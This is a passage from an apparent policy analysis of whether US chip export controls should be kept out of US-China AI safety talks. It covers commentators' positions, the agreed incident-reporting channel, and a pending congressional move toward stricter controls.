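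McGuire wants tighter chip controls and argues that they would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants to keep the controls out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject any exchange of chips for restraint and warn against using the talks to weaken Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to give up open-weight models. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu.

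Keeping chip controls out of the talks has worked so far, since the governments agreed on the channel for reporting incidents while their dispute over chips continued. But reporting incidents requires little sacrifice from either side. A ceiling would require much more from both, and China would probably want chips in return. The United States can't offer them if the controls are never up for discussion, and if it does offer them, it strengthens the country best placed to break the agreement.

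Congress may make such an exchange harder. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). If the controls become law without a presidential waiver, the president would need Congress's consent to loosen them for China.
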